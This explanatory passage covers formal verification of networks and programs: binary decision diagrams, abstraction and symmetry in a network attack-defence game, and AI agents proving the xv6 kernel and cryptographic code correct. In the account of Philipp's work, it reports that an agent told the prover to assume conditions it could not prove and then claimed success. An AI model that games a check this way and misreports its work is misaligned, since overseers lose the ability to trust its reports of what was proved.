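Much of the tool's speed comes from symbolic representation, which stores a set of states as a description instead of a list. *ATL\*AS* uses binary decision diagrams, which are flow charts of yes-or-no questions that store repeated branches only once. In a 20-host network, "the database is isolated" takes a few questions about one host but covers 19 trillion arrangements of the others. On the simpler test problem, a version of the tool that listed states one by one needed over 27 hours for nearly 500,000 states. The symbolic version handled about six times as many in a fraction of the time.

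The drawback is that a diagram's size is hard to predict, because it depends on the order of the questions. Suppose ten servers, each with five possible statuses, must always have the same status as their ten backups. If the question about each server is followed by the one about its backup, the diagram stays small. If the questions about all the servers come first, the diagram needs a separate branch for each of the 5¹⁰ combinations of server statuses, nearly ten million.

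Abstraction makes the model smaller by merging states whose differences do not matter. In the five-host game, "compromised" and "detected" hosts count the same under both rules and respond alike to every action that matters, so one status can replace the two. The record of whether the rules have held can also be dropped, since the statuses show it and the game ends once a rule is broken. With n hosts, that leaves 4ⁿ × 2 × 3 positions, from four statuses per host, two possible turns and zero to two destroy actions. For 20 hosts this is 6.6 × 10¹², about 700 times fewer than before, and the answer is the same.

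If 18 of the 20 hosts are interchangeable workstations, each with the same links to the others, to the database and to the backup, the model only has to record how many workstations are in each status. There are 1,330 ways to divide 18 hosts among four statuses, so the game has 16 × 1,330 × 6 = 127,680 positions, fewer than the original game with five hosts.

A forgotten VPN setting on one workstation would break this symmetry. The designer can keep the small model by giving all 18 workstations the extra link. This only strengthens the attacker, so any defence found in the model still works on the real network. But if no defence exists in the model, the reason may be the 17 links that the real network lacks. If the designer leaves the VPN link out instead, the proof does not cover the real network.

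Engineers can also split a system into parts and agree what each part must guarantee to the others. Two zones of ten hosts have 469 million positions each, and solving them separately means examining about five million times fewer positions than solving all 20 hosts together. Each zone then needs its own defender and rules that fit within that zone. Suppose the database is in the first zone and its backup in the second. The rule "never both compromised" spans the two, so the designers might replace it with a rule for the second zone that the backup is never compromised. This is stricter than necessary, and the second zone's defender may be able to meet it only by isolating the backup permanently. If the defender cannot meet it at all, the whole network may still have a defence that the split has ruled out.

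The largest recent example of splitting is the proof of a program, xv6, a small operating-system kernel for teaching. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) used AI agents to prove it correct in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*. Eight processor cores can run the kernel's code at once, and their steps can interleave in a vast number of ways. The proof deals with one function on one core at a time. Each piece of code may access only the memory it owns, and a lock passes ownership from one core to another. Every function has a written specification, and checks in separate files confirm that its callers rely on exactly that specification.

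Joining the separately proved parts exposed a bug. Output from user programs and the kernel's own debugging messages both reach the console through the same hardware queue. The agents had proved each route correct on the assumption that it had sole ownership of the queue, so the two proofs could not be combined. In the real kernel, the queue could overflow if both routes wrote to it at the same time.

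### The price of a program proof

seL4, the microkernel used in HACMS, is the usual evidence that program proofs take too much effort. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) puts the original proof effort at about 20 person-years, somewhat below the total of 27 given earlier. A comparison with xv6 shows that this figure is out of date as a guide to proof effort.

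| | seL4 | xv6 |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly | 6,657 lines of C and assembly |
| Proof | About 200,000 lines | About 1.6 million lines |
| Effort | About 20 person-years | 102 days for two researchers with AI agents |
| Processor cores | One | Eight |
| Hardware | Partly assumed to behave | Modelled in detail, including power failures |

The AI subscriptions for xv6 cost under $3,000, excluding rented computers. The work uncovered ten bugs in the kernel and one in a program that runs on it. When the code changed, an agent repaired the proofs in 35 minutes with two prompts in the median case.

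The comparison makes the xv6 result look better than it is in some respects. xv6 comes from the researchers' own university, and the researchers are experts who wrote 160,000 words of instructions to the agents. Their theorem restricts which outputs the system may produce, but does not guarantee that it will produce any or that one process cannot leak data to another. By contrast, seL4's proofs also cover security properties.

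AI systems improved quickly at this work. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) collected 12,504 formal specifications and tested nine language models on writing programs with proofs for 6,861 of them. At least one model succeeded on 82 per cent of the tasks in the language Dafny, 44 per cent in Verus and 27 per cent in Lean. The best single model for each language succeeded on 68, 31 and 18 per cent respectively. Dafny and Verus use SMT solvers to fill in many proof steps, while in Lean the model has to supply more of them. Most solutions were under 100 lines long. In a sample of successful solutions, about 9 per cent of the specifications were too weak.

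Larger projects still looked difficult in early 2026. Zhang and colleagues trained a small model that proved 52 per cent of 660 theorems from seL4, using definitions and lemmas that people had already written. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) describes a typical seL4 theorem that two reasoning models failed to prove because they misapplied one of the project's own proof methods. In July, *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) pointed out that earlier benchmarks left out concurrency and shared memory, which make real systems hard to verify. The xv6 proof, which covers both, appeared in September.

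In *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026), AI agents wrote nearly all of a collection of about 78,000 lines of code that includes encryption routines and prototypes of network security software (VPN and SSH). An automatic prover confirmed that the code met all 49,280 required conditions. Supervising the agent on one encryption scheme took about six hours, while a junior developer took six weeks to do comparable work by hand. Philipp estimates a 20- to 40-fold time saving, based only on this comparison.

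The proofs for the VPN and SSH software establish only that the code is free of run-time errors, such as reading outside its memory. The SSH code passed every proof with two fields swapped in the calculation of its encryption keys, and the mistake was found when the code could not exchange encrypted data with a standard SSH program. An agent also told the prover to assume some conditions it could not prove, then reported success. As proofs become easier to produce, more of the remaining work is checking what has been proved.

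Size still limits what can be proved. The 54 million lines that DARPA's finalists searched are about 8,000 times as much code as xv6. At xv6's ratio of proof to code, verifying them would take 13 billion lines of proof. A computer that checks the xv6 proof in 81 minutes would need about 15 months to check the whole proof, although many computers could share the work.

### Faster proof search in the same state space

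A single kilobyte of memory has about 10²⁴⁶⁶ possible contents, so xv6 has far more states than the 20-host game. Its proof succeeds without shrinking the state space or checking states one by one, because it relies on invariants, which are statements that hold at the start and that every possible step preserves.

The same approach can work for a network. The defence that isolates the database on the first turn and then repairs any destroyed host keeps both rules with 20 hosts or 20,000, for the same reasons as with five. Proving this takes a few lines, whereas the backward algorithm would have to work through 4.6 × 10¹⁵ positions to establish the same result for 20 hosts. The number of positions, which critics cite, is therefore a valid objection to the algorithm but does not show that the network is beyond proof.

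If the algorithm finishes, it always determines which side wins. An AI prover searching for a short argument can look for a winning strategy for the defender and another for the attacker, but it may find neither, even though one of the two must exist. Better AI cannot remove the worst cases either, because every correct method for checking ATL\* takes doubly exponential time on some inputs. Real networks may rarely resemble those inputs, but the 2026 proofs described here concern programs, so they offer little evidence either way.

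Short arguments also depend on choosing the right concepts, which Kaashoek and Zeldovich found their agents "not at all good at". For the file system, the agents described every function in terms of the raw contents of disk blocks, and the specifications became too long and fragile to finish. The agents completed the proofs after the researchers made them reason about files and directories instead. In the network examples, the corresponding step is to notice that 18 workstations are interchangeable, or that the links between the other hosts no longer matter once the database is isolated.
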